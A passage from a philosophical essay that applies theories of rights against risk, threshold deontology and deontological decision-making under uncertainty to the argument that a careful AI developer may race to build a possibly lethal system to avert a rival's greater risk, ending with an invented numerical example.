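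Oberdiek's view explains rather well why the sleeper in Russian roulette has a complaint, since for a moment he had no safe option. But toasters and cars also narrow people's safe options slightly, so Oberdiek still needs to say how much narrowing is too much. Smith notes that treating risk as a harm to autonomy redescribes the old problems without immediately solving them.

### Paying for a risk

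People who endanger others often pay them compensation. Nozick set out three policies that a society could adopt towards a risky act. It could ban the act, allow it as long as the agent compensates anyone who actually gets hurt, or require the agent to compensate everyone put at risk, whether or not they get hurt.

Nozick thought that fear was one good reason to ban a risky act. If you told a man that you might break his arm in the next month, and would pay him $2,000 if you did, he would spend the month jumping at noises, even if the money would fully make up for the injury. If the law allowed such arrangements, people who never got hurt would also live in fear, and nobody would compensate them. But banning every risky act would mean giving up mining and railways, which may endanger passers-by as much as a mild game of Russian roulette but are far more valuable. Nozick did not find a rule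 that settled every case, but he was sure that residents near a factory need not compensate its owner for forbidding a very dangerous manufacturing process, however efficient it might be.

McCarthy shows that paying only the injured can be as good as paying everyone. If someone who doesn't mind gambling with money faces a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, either $10 now or a guarantee of $100 if the loss occurs makes up for the risk. The guarantee is usually much cheaper to run. With a one-in-10,000 risk, an agent who pays everyone in advance makes about 10,000 payments for every one made by an agent who pays only the injured. The guarantee also doesn't require anyone to know the probability. Because paying only the injured can be enough, a driver owes nothing to the pedestrians he misses, even if he infringed their rights slightly.

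A guarantee of compensation has value only if someone will be there to pay it and someone to receive it. Compensation is difficult even when only one person dies. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* discusses a hospital visitor whom medical researchers accidentally expose to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If the courts wait to see whether she falls ill, no sum is likely to be enough to compensate her. Nozick suggested that people could sell the right to a payment due after their death, and so enjoy the money while alive.

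None of these devices would work for extinction, which would leave no victims to pay, no heirs, no insurers and no courts. Nobody would buy a right to be paid after everyone is dead. Developers would have to pay people in advance. If everyone would accept a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of death (a made-up price, and probably too low), a developer whose system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would owe the world's eight billion people $8 billion. At the same rate, a developer whose system carried a 10% chance would owe each person $100,000, or $800 trillion in total, which is about seven times what the world produces in a year. Many people would refuse such a large risk at any price.

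Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to risk more damage than anyone could realistically repair. A developer of potentially lethal AI would find it very hard to meet that standard.

### Hansson's fair exchange

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Sven Ove Hansson (2003) assumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. He considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them gain from being able to travel. The legal scholar Charles Fried had earlier proposed a similar arrangement, a pool in which people permit each other to impose normal risks of death. Nozick objected that a child who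 dies in an accident never gets a comparable benefit in return.

Hansson's test seems the most useful of these proposals for everyday risks, because it explains why driving is allowed even though it is dangerous. Large total benefits are not enough to pass the test, since the arrangement must also be good for the person at risk. The race argument fits part of this test well, because if a careful developer really does avert more risk than it imposes, the exposure works to nearly everyone's advantage.

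Whether the exchange is equitable is another matter. Motorists endanger each other, but a farmer in Kenya cannot expose the head of an AI company to a 10% chance of death in return. The company's shareholders also stand to gain far more than the farmer does. A defender of racing could reply that survival is a large benefit and that everyone would share it equally, but this doesn't explain why a handful of people should run the exchange. (How far it needs the farmer's consent is a separate question.)

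### The 10% developer and the one-in-a-million developer

Suppose two developers each build a system that might kill everyone. One estimates the chance at 10%, similar to the figures that senior people in the industry give for AI as a whole. The other estimates it at one in a million.

| View | 10% chance | One-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every risk infringes a right (McCarthy) | Infringes everyone's right and needs an enormous justification, if any would do | Infringes everyone's right, but only slightly in each case |
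| Only probable enough harms count | Infringes everyone's right | Probably infringes nobody's |
| Only normal enough harms count (Smith) | Infringes everyone's right | Depends on why the chance is so low |
| Risk removes safe options (Oberdiek) | Infringes everyone's right | Narrows everyone's options a little |
| Risk needs a fair exchange (Hansson) | Infringes everyone's right unless the exchange is fair and benefits each person | Must pass the same test, but more easily |
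| Only harm infringes a claim (Thomson) | Infringes claims only if the harm comes | Infringes claims only if the harm comes |

On every view that grants a right against risk, the first developer's act infringes that right, at least until the developer can show that the exchange is fair. A 10% chance of death is 100,000 times the risk from McCarthy's Sunday driver, and no plausible cutoff would permit it. If a system that its builders did not know how to align killed people, the deaths would need no special explanation. Nobody can avoid a danger to the whole planet, whereas Oberdiek's walker could have taken the other path. The first developer therefore needs premise 5.

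The one-in-a-million developer is harder to judge. Each person faces the same risk as in McCarthy's river, but far more people are exposed. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes this seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. Unlike the people along the river, everyone would also live or die together, so almost certainly nobody would die.

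On Smith's view, it matters why the probability of extinction is low. The developer is like the man making toast if extinction would require several independent safeguards to fail in unexpected ways, but like someone playing Russian roulette with a great many chambers if extinction is just one unlikely outcome of a random process. Dario Amodei's insistence that building AI is not like rolling dice therefore has some moral importance, apart from what it implies about the odds.

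Small risks also add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. At 2% per release, extinction would become more likely than not after 35 releases. A thousand releases at one in a million each would carry a total risk of about one in a thousand. Thomson similarly says that throwing a single log onto the highway may endanger hardly anyone, but that the danger grows dramatically if the law lets everybody do it.

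It is also unclear how the second developer could know that its risk is so small. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver carefully and concluding that it is empty. If somebody then asked to point it at his head and pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse, because he might have made a mistake. A developer who calculates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster must likewise consider that the calculation may be wrong. If there is even a 1% chance that the true risk is 10%, the overall risk is at least one in a thousand, a thousand times what the developer reported. Häggström thinks that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release anything.

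A sceptic about rights against risk can still call the first developer reckless. Thomson holds that imposing a high risk of death is wrong, even if the victims are unharmed, unless something in the circumstances makes it permissible. The developer will reply that the averted risk makes it permissible. This reply is easier to make to the sceptic than to McCarthy, because the sceptic cannot invoke a right against risk to demand that the averted risk be *much* greater than the imposed one.

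But the sceptic still believes that people have a claim against being harmed, and the developer has a one-in-ten chance of infringing that claim for everyone alive. If the system is going to kill everyone, Thomson would say that the developer ought not to build it, however good the odds looked beforehand. The developer cannot find out in time whether it will. If it does, nobody will be left to hold the developer to account, so anyone who wants to do that has to do it while the harm is still only a risk.

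## How a right can give way: threshold deontology

A developer who creates a 10% chance of killing everyone needs a reason strong enough to override a right. Under threshold deontology, an agent may break a constraint only if doing so would prevent a sufficiently large harm. This is less strict than absolutism, which allows no exceptions, but much stricter than consequentialism, which requires only better results.

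On this view, the surgeon may not kill to save five people, but the agent may shoot the bystander to save several million. Some threshold deontologists think the agent must act once the stakes pass the threshold. The race argument doesn't depend on that stronger claim, because its conclusion is only that a developer may build the system.

Other deontologists have tried to avoid choosing between a threshold and an absolute ban. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts and finds them all evasive. Elizabeth Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider breaking a moral rule to avert a disaster. Bernard Williams thought such situations lie beyond morality and that people in them just act, although he expected them to do whatever prevented the catastrophe. Neither answer helps an AI company decide whether to train its next model.

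### Nozick, Moore, Thomson and Brennan

In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick asked whether constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore (1989) wrote *Torture and the Balance of Evils* in response to the Landau Commission, an Israeli inquiry into the interrogation of terrorist suspects. The commission had concluded that the security service's past methods were "largely to be defended, both morally and legally". The legal scholar Larry Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, recounts that Moore declared himself a "threshold deontologist" in this article. On Moore's view, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but torture becomes permissible, and perhaps mandatory, if it would save enough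 people.

Moore set the threshold very high. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes him as saying that almost none of an interrogator's real decisions, and perhaps none, would reach it. Below the threshold, Moore wanted the ban on torturing innocents to be as strict as an absolutist's. He compared the constraint to a dam, an image he credited to Joseph Raz. Water can rise high behind a dam without getting through, but it spills over once it reaches the top.

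Thomson, writing at about the same time, thought that an agent may infringe a claim if doing so is sufficiently better for the people who gain than respecting it would be for those who lose. The more the infringement would hurt the person who holds the claim, the more stringent the claim is, and the greater this difference must be. But she resisted adding up gains to different people. In Transplant, each of the five patients stands to gain a life and the sixth person stands to lose one, so none of the five has more at stake than the sixth. Applied strictly, her view would not permit killing one person to save even a million such patients, which puts her closer than Moore to the absolutists on killing.

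Thomson also considered whether it matters where the danger comes from. In one variant, the Mafia will murder five recovering patients unless the surgeon kills a healthy young man. In another, the surgeon poisoned the five for their money and has since repented. Thomson says he may not kill the young man in either case, though she grants that people are under much more pressure to undo their own killings than to prevent someone else's. If she is right, a developer can't claim a lower threshold on the grounds that the danger it hopes to avert comes from a reckless rival rather than from nature.

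In *Thresholds for Rights*, Samantha Brennan (1995) split the threshold into three tests, which Cook sets out. First, the total at stake must be large enough for the right in question, and it takes far more to justify killing someone than punching them on the nose. Second, a person's stake counts toward that total only if it is more than trivial, so preventing any number of minor headaches could not justify a murder. Third, at least one beneficiary must have as much to lose as the person whose right the agent infringes.

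Cook challenges the last test with an example. Suppose a million people will each lose a thumb unless someone removes one person's arm. Brennan would forbid removing the arm, because nobody in the million stands to lose an arm. But if one more person is in danger of losing an arm, all the thumbs count. That result is odd, but some limit on adding up small benefits seems right, and the race argument would satisfy Brennan's limit, because everyone's life is at stake on both sides. A developer who took the same risk for slightly faster economic growth would fail Brennan's tests, however many people got richer.

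### Fixed and proportional thresholds

In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Zamir and Medina (2010) think that threshold deontology fits both common moral opinion and the law, but lacks the rigour of economic analysis. They propose using a mathematical function to decide whether someone may infringe a constraint, and they apply this method to free speech, contract law and the fight against terrorism.

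The two simplest functions use the harm an act prevents, B, and the harm it does, H. Under a fixed threshold, the act is permissible when B − H > T, where T is a set amount. Under a proportional threshold, it is permissible when B > kH, where k is greater than 1. Setting T to zero or k to 1 gives the ordinary consequentialist answer. Absolutists think no value of T or k is high enough to make the act permissible.

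Suppose, for illustration, that T is 99 lives and k is 100. An agent who kills one person must save more than 100 people under either formula.

| People killed (H) | People saved (B) | Fixed threshold: B − H > 99 | Proportional threshold: B > 100H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 1 | 1,000 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Permitted | Forbidden: more than 100,000 needed |
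| 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Permitted | Forbidden: more than 100 million needed |

The formulas give the same result when there is one victim, but different results as the number of victims grows. A fixed threshold requires a surplus of more than 99 lives saved in total, however many people are killed, while a proportional threshold requires that surplus for each person killed. In the last row, the fixed threshold permits killing a million people in one city to save 1,000,100 in another, which hardly anyone who refuses to kill one patient to save five would accept. Raising T only moves the problem to a larger H, because any fixed number is small compared with a large enough H.

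Fixed thresholds also fail for minor harms. If an agent had to save 99 lives on balance before breaking a stranger's finger, people would hardly ever be permitted to do minor harm to prevent serious harm. A defender of fixed thresholds would need a separate T for each kind of wrong, which is close to a proportional threshold.

Another weakness of fixed thresholds is that whether an act is permitted can depend on how the agent groups its actions. Killing one person to save 55 fails the test, since the net gain is only 54. But if an agent does this twice and counts both acts as a single plan, the net gain is 108 and the plan passes. A proportional threshold avoids this problem, because two acts that each fall short of the required ratio also fall short when combined.

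The proportional version also has a problem at very large scales. With about eight billion people alive and k at 100, nobody could justify killing 80 million, because there aren't enough people to save. If killing one billion people were the only way to save the other seven billion, the proportional threshold would forbid it and the fixed one would permit it. I doubt many people feel sure about that case.

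The race argument falls into this uncertain territory, since the harm on each side is the death of everyone. Premise 4 requires the averted risk to be "much greater" than the imposed risk, which could mean greater by a large amount or many times greater. (How to apply either formula to harms that are only probable is a further problem.)

### What the agent still owes

A rescuer who justifiably takes a stranger's boat still owes the owner something, and so does someone who justifiably does far worse to a victim. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to a charity. Janik kills an innocent bystander because that is the only way to stop a bomb that would have killed 10,001 people.

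We would admire Claudia for acting eagerly and feeling proud afterwards. If Janik felt the same way, we would worry about him. We expect him to hesitate, to mourn, and perhaps to honour the person he killed. If only the totals mattered, it would be hard to explain why the two should feel so differently.

Johnson thinks Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic-remorse. This feeling is stronger than the regret of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, because Janik chose to kill. It differs from ordinary remorse because Janik should not have done otherwise and has no reason to reform. Someone who feels tragic-remorse accepts responsibility for the harm and often owes some kind of reparation.

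Cook agrees that the agent owes amends, but says that even a permitted infringement remains wrong to some extent. Someone who tortured one innocent person to save a city would have done the right thing but should still apologise. Johnson denies that the act is wrong at all. The disagreement makes little difference to the victim, who is owed an apology either way.

By this standard, a developer who sincerely accepted the race argument should not celebrate launching a dangerous model. It would owe an explanation to everyone it endangered and, unlike Janik, would have time to give it in advance. Anthropic's risk reports, which have to explain whether a model's benefits justify its dangers, are at least the right kind of document for this.

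### Why that number?

Critics have pressed threshold deontologists hardest on where the threshold lies. Cook reports an example from Anthony Ellis's 1992 criticism. Terrorists have kidnapped one person and will kill that person unless we murder someone else. A threshold deontologist says we must refuse. Now suppose the terrorists have hijacked a plane carrying 400 people and make the same demand. The threshold deontologist will probably say we may commit the murder. The answer changes somewhere between one and 400, and Ellis asks where and why.

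He thinks any answer would be arbitrary because the two considerations have no common unit. A deontologist regards murder as wrong in itself, whatever its consequences, but saving the 400 lives matters as a consequence of the murder. Larry Alexander similarly asks why the threshold for justifying torture should be 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000.

One reply is that vagueness is common and usually harmless. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men plainly are bald. In the same way, five lives could clearly fall short of the threshold and five million clearly meet it, with unclear cases in between. This answers the demand for an exact number, but Ellis could accept a vague threshold and still ask why it lies around the hundreds rather than the millions.

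Cook tries to answer that too, by replacing the single threshold with a range. In Ellis's example, the murder might be forbidden if it would save fewer than 50 people, permitted if it would save between 50 and 100, and required if it would save more than 100. To find the ends of the range, Cook would ask people for their considered judgements and take something like an average. He says common sense is the right place to look because threshold deontology is supposed to describe common-sense morality.

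The range is plausible, but the averaging is not. Ellis had already objected that if everybody happened to agree on 50 and nobody could say why, the agreement would be "an utterly bizarre mystery" and we would learn nothing about morality from it. Cook replies that we would learn how people weigh the two considerations, which is true, but people can weigh them badly. He leaves out committed absolutists and consequentialists because their intuitions conflict with common sense. He also allows the threshold to vary between cultures, but doesn't say whose would apply to a danger to the whole world.

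I think a better reply is that people often weigh different kinds of reasons without a common unit. For example, someone may have to choose between keeping a promise to a friend and helping an injured stranger. There is no formula for how bad the injury must be to justify breaking the promise, but a severed artery is enough and a paper cut is not. The threshold is then the point at which the reasons for saving people become stronger than the reason not to kill, rather than an extra rule.

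This identifies the easy cases, though it doesn't produce a number. A developer that averted a thousand times as much danger as it imposed would pass most proposed thresholds, and one that averted only slightly more than it imposed would fail them. The problem for the race argument is that its defenders rarely say how large they think the ratio is.

### Hostages at the threshold

Larry Alexander also argues that threshold deontology has strange implications even if we know the threshold. Cook discusses three of his cases, all on the assumption that the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

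In the first case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his innocent mother on live television until he calls and reveals where one hostage is. Now only 99 are in danger, so it seems the police must stop. They have then tortured a woman to save one person, which the threshold was supposed to rule out.

Cook says that they should continue, because the torture is a single process that the rescue of all 100 hostages justifies from start to finish. If the terrorist were going to stop talking after 50 rescues, the torture would have been wrong from the beginning. But a second police force, whose terrorist has taken only 99 hostages, would face the same choice as the first force does after its first rescue. On Cook's view, the second force must not begin, while the first must carry on. The only difference is that the first force has already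 tortured somebody and saved one hostage, and it is hard to see why that should be a reason for more torture.

Another terrorist has taken only 99 hostages, all in one place, which is too few to permit torturing the mother. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, where he could not escape in time. This brings the number of lives at stake to 100, and torturing her becomes permissible. They torture her, and everybody survives. The man may even be better off, because the explosion might have injured him where he was before.

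Cook's answer here is much stronger. He says that luring the man was wrong because the police used him as a means of making the torture permissible. An agent may not create part of an emergency in order to claim the permissions that come with it. Similarly, an AI developer whose racing makes its rivals hurry increases the danger it can later cite as its reason to keep racing. Unlike the police, it may not have intended this, but it would still be relying on a danger it helped create.

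The third case involves the terrorist's innocent brother and sister. There are 100 hostages, so the police may torture one sibling but not both. They torture both because they aren't sure that torturing one will be enough. Larry Alexander asks whose right they violated. Cook replies that the wrong was impersonal and was done to neither sibling. This seems to me a poor answer for a deontologist to give, since much of the appeal of rights is that victims have a complaint of their own. It would be simpler to say that the police wronged both siblings by carrying out an impermissible plan.

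These cases damage the theory less than they first appear to, because they depend on a threshold so sharp that one life can change the answer. With a blurred threshold, the answers would change less abruptly. But the case of the man in the wheelchair would still be a problem, because the police could always endanger enough people to clearly exceed it.

### Whether rights survive the threshold

A proportional threshold gives the same answers as a form of consequentialism that counts every death the agent causes k times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this possible equivalence as one sign that threshold deontology might reduce to consequentialism. Saul Smilansky thinks people who hold such views are really pluralists, who care about constraints and consequences and let each sometimes override the other. Cook objects that the two are nowhere near equal in weight. Thomas Nagel,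 for example, suggested 50 lives as the point at which killing one innocent person might be permissible, and a theory that weights constraints that heavily will nearly always agree with absolutism in practice.

Larry Alexander's underlying complaint, which matters more than the theory's name, is that people seem to become resources for others once enough people are at stake. Johnson offers the most interesting answer, arguing that respect for persons leads to thresholds without any help from consequentialism. Respecting people means not treating them in certain ways, but also acknowledging them when our choices affect them. The 10,001 people near Janik's bomb have as much dignity as the bystander. If no number of them could change his decision, she says, he is not really taking them into account.

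Johnson borrows two terms. People are *inviolable* to the extent that others may not harm them, and *unignorable* to the extent that others may not allow them to come to harm. Absolutism makes everyone as inviolable as possible, but less unignorable than they would be under a threshold. She explains why the threshold is high by relying on the usual deontological view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. She admits that these arguments don't establish where the threshold is.

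An absolutist can resist part of Johnson's argument. Someone who refuses to kill the bystander might still spend a fortune, break a dozen promises or run into the building to save the 10,001. The 10,001 would then have greatly affected what the agent did, though not whether the agent killed. The argument shows that absolutism has unwelcome consequences, but not that absolutists fail to respect the people who die.

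### The absolutist's case

Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Most readers now find it alarming, but there is a serious argument for the absolutism behind it. A person's life does not belong to the people whom their death could save, whether there are five of them or a million. Each of the million can lose only one life, the same as the victim. If a right gives way whenever enough people would be saved by overriding it, then it protects its holder only when respecting it does little harm to others.

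Absolutists can also reply that in Ellis's hijacking and Thomson's Mafia case, the deaths would be murders, and the murderers would be responsible for them. They can add that blackmailers have less reason to target a person who is known never to kill innocents than one who is known to do so once enough lives are at stake. These replies don't help when the danger is an earthquake or a disease, and they don't protect the passengers if the terrorists are not bluffing.

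The absolutists' most practical argument is that thresholds give people a reason to declare emergencies. Whoever decides whether a threshold has been reached is often the one who wants to cross it. Moore wrote about torture because a government inquiry had defended the methods of the government's own security service. Many people in the West condemn all deliberate killing of civilians, but Benbaji (2010) observes in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* that many of them also think the ban gives way when a moral catastrophe is imminent.

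People also make similar arguments about ordinary policy, which suggests that the absolutists have a point. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if executions deter enough murders, the state may be morally required to carry them out. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* replies that accepting threshold deontology does not commit anyone to that conclusion, even if executions deter a substantial number of murders.

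An AI company is badly placed to answer this worry because it estimates both the danger its rivals pose and the danger of its own system, and it makes money if the comparison favours it. This can distort the result even if its staff are honest.

But a principle can be correct even if people abuse it. People also falsely claim self-defence, and we don't conclude that nobody may defend themselves. Threshold deontologists can also require a very strong case from anyone who claims an emergency. Nagel, as Cook quotes him, would keep to absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them was "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Moore adds that sincerity is not enough. A terrorist may honestly believe that killing civilians will do more good in the long run, but he is mistaken, so the legal defence of necessity does not protect him. Nor would it protect an interrogator who made the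 same mistake about torturing a child.

Some threshold deontologists, including Moore, also apply thresholds to the freedom morality usually gives us to pursue our own projects without always doing what is best for everyone. If a large enough catastrophe can override a stranger's right not to be harmed, it can surely override an agent's freedom to put its own plans first. A company that invokes the threshold to justify risking everybody's life could then hardly claim that the same danger does not oblige it to give up revenue, share its safety research with competitors or let outsiders check its figures.

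## Applying a threshold when both dangers are uncertain

The two formulas for a threshold assume that the agent knows how many people will die and how many will be saved. An AI developer knows neither, because its system might kill everyone or nobody, and so might its rival's. The developer therefore has to work out what a constraint against killing requires when an act only might kill.

Anyone applying a threshold has to do so before knowing what will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Although she knows that one of them would be better than A, she should obviously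 prescribe A, because what she ought to do depends on her evidence.

An absolutist can't easily multiply by probabilities as consequentialists do, because it is unclear what a tenth of an absolute ban would be. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three things an absolutist could say:

- **Any chance of breaking the constraint is too much.** But this brings back the problem of paralysis. If you must never break a promise, then whatever you do today might break one you have forgotten.
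- **The constraint applies only when the agent is certain of breaking it.** But people are almost never certain, so it would hardly ever apply.
- **The constraint applies above some cut-off, such as a 10% chance.** Below the cut-off, good enough results can justify the act.

The cut-off sounds the most sensible, and courts do something similar when they convict people on less than perfect proof. But the cut-off causes problems when someone acts more than once.

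### Two skiers and a rifle

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used a case about skiers to show this in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), and Tarsney retells it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You believe that you ought to kill a murderer to protect the victims, but that you must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. You don't know whether the skiers are trying to kill people or are unaware that they are endangering anyone.

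Suppose, for illustration, that the cut-off is a 10% chance of shooting an innocent person, and that each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may shoot either skier, because each shooting alone carries a risk below the cut-off. But if you shoot both, the chance that at least one was innocent is 1 − 0.91 × 0.91, or about 17%. That is above the cut-off, so you may not shoot both.

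Jackson and Smith then suppose that you are a good enough shot to kill both skiers with one bullet. That looks like a single act with a 17% chance of killing an innocent person. It would be strange if you were allowed to save all twenty people with two bullets but not with one.

Huemer says the cut-off breaks a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, then doing both is permissible. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb with two wires, where cutting either one alone makes the bomb safe but cutting both sets it off. The skier case is different because shooting one skier doesn't affect whether the other is innocent.

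Forbidding only intended killing would help an absolutist deal with uncertainty only in cases where the agents, like AI developers, intend no deaths. A bomber pilot may not know whether civilians will die, but he can know that he isn't aiming at them. The restriction doesn't help with the skiers, since you intend to kill them and are unsure only whether they are innocent.

### What to add up

An absolutist might say that the cut-off applies to all your actions taken together. On this view, you may shoot either skier but not both. Huemer tests this reply on criminal trials, because many absolutists would allow killing an innocent threat, while the ban on knowingly punishing the innocent is much less controversial.

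Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of a 10% cut-off, or one in 10,000, about 100 of every million people convicted would be innocent. At least one wrongful conviction would be practically certain. If the risks from separate convictions are added together, no large society could permissibly have a criminal justice system.

Counting each jury's risks separately is hardly better, because the defendant's fate would depend on what the jurors had done in an earlier trial. With a 5% cut-off, a new jury could convict a defendant who was 95% likely to be guilty, but a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would have to be about 99% sure of guilt.

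AI companies raise the same problem. If the threshold applies to each model separately, a company can stay under it by taking many small steps. If it applies to the whole industry, a newcomer with the safest system might have to stay out because reckless rivals had already used up the permitted risk.

Huemer argues that this problem affects any theory on which one kind of reason outranks another, whatever the amounts. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for instance, suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away, and two struggling artists each need $10,000. Each has a chance of producing a masterpiece that is just below the cut-off. Either gift on its own would be a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But if you fund both artists, the chance that at least one produces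 a masterpiece is above the cut-off, so the two gifts together outrank any amount of help for the poor. Someone who thought extinction infinitely worse than every other harm would face the same difficulty.

### What each person can object to

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the cut-off by arguing that the paradox disappears if a constraint rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object to a 9% chance that you are wrongly killing him, but shooting the second skier doesn't strengthen that objection. Neither skier's risk exceeds the 10% cut-off, so you may shoot both. By the same reasoning, courts may convict people, provided that each defendant has only a small chance of wrongful conviction.

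Huemer replies with the example of a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, where there is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent and a 90% chance that all are enemy fighters. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

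If nobody may face more than a 10% risk, the soldier must not shoot the brother. But he may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being in the one the computer picks. That can't be right, because the number of people who will have a complaint has to matter as well as each individual's complaint.

Even without this objection, the reply would do little to help AI developers. As Huemer notes, it fails when two acts endanger the same person. Such cases may be unusual among skiers and defendants, but every AI system that could kill everyone endangers the same eight billion people. If two companies' models each carry an independent 9% chance of killing a woman in Lagos, she can object to a combined risk of about 17%.

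Christian Tarsney proposes instead that absolutists judge each choice on its own and never the combination. You may shoot both skiers because you may shoot each of them. He counts shooting both with one bullet as two choices, even though you pull the trigger once. He admits that this has an awkward result. If you can only shoot both or neither, you face a single choice with a 17% risk, and you must let twenty people die. You would have been allowed to save them if you could also have shot the skiers separately.

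He also shows how hard it is to allow small risks of killing an innocent person while forbidding certain ones. His argument goes in steps:

1. Someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. A thousand people in different places may therefore each do so, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is now about 99.996%.
3. One person may do the same thing a thousand times during her life.
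4. She may do all thousand at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. She may use a master button that has the same effect.
6. She may press the master button even if it is the only one.
7. She may press it even if the risks are linked, so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. She may press it even if she knows their names.

By the end, she is knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should resist at step 6, which combines a thousand choices into one, but none of the steps is easy to reject. The argument is much less of a problem for threshold deontologists, since many of them would accept killing ten people to save 10,000.

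### Shrinking a risk or ignoring it

Huemer's own solution is to give every reason a finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the reason applies. If the reason against an act certain to kill an innocent person has weight *W*, the reason against an act with probability *p* of killing one has weight *p* × *W*. This doesn't require consequentialism, because *W* can be very large.

Discounting a killing by the chance that the victim is innocent works well with a proportional threshold. Suppose that killing one innocent person counts as heavily as losing 100 lives. Shooting one skier, who has a 9% chance of being innocent, then counts as heavily as losing nine lives, and it saves ten. Shooting both counts as heavily as losing 18 and saves 20. You may therefore shoot either or both, however many bullets you use.

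Tarsney complains that this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. That may be a serious problem for an absolutist. But a threshold deontologist already accepts that enough lives can outweigh a right, so it seems a small further step to accept that fewer lives can outweigh a smaller chance of infringing one.

Another method is to ignore any risk whose probability falls below a cut-off. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that this can allow absolutists to make toast despite the small chance of starting a fire. He calls the method "discounting", but it is quite different from reducing a risk's weight in proportion to its probability. Because risks below the cut-off count for nothing, someone could accept many of them one by one and together they could make a catastrophe likely, as with the chemical in McCarthy's river.

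The right cut-off is also hard to determine. Tarsney has the most rigorous answer. He starts from stochastic dominance, the principle that you shouldn't choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails is better than one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

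Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. If you believe promises are absolute, keeping one is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. The outcomes where you promised nothing fall in between, and of those, going to the game is better than painting. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting and going are equally likely to turn out at least as well as going when you promised nothing. Only painting could lead to the best outcome, and only going could lead to the worst, so you should paint. At 49%, going is slightly more likely than painting to turn out at least as well as going when you promised nothing, so the argument no longer forbids it.

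A 50% cut-off may be acceptable for promises, but not for killing. Tarsney agrees that a judge should worry about punishing someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He presents dominance as a minimum requirement and leaves room for stricter ones. The minimum rules out little, since an AI developer with a 10% chance of killing everyone would easily meet it.

Multiplying by probability is problematic when the chances are very small. Häggström points out that some estimates of how many people could live in the future are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending humanity would amount to trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, such calculations would make it wrong to cross the street. There may be a good case for ignoring chances that tiny, but nobody in the AI debate is talking about 10⁻³⁰. A risk of 5% or 10% should count, and the sensible way to count it is to weight it by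 its probability.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The chance that everyone dies is 10% if the careful developer leads and 20% if its rival leads. If the careful developer races, each has a 50% chance of leading. If it abstains, there is a 90% chance that the rival builds the system and a 10% chance that nobody does.

| Source of danger | If the careful developer races | If it abstains |
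|---|---|---|
| Careful developer's system | 0.5 × 10% = 5% | 0% |
| Rival's system | 0.5 × 20% = 10% | 0.9 × 20% = 18% |
| Total | 15% | 18% |

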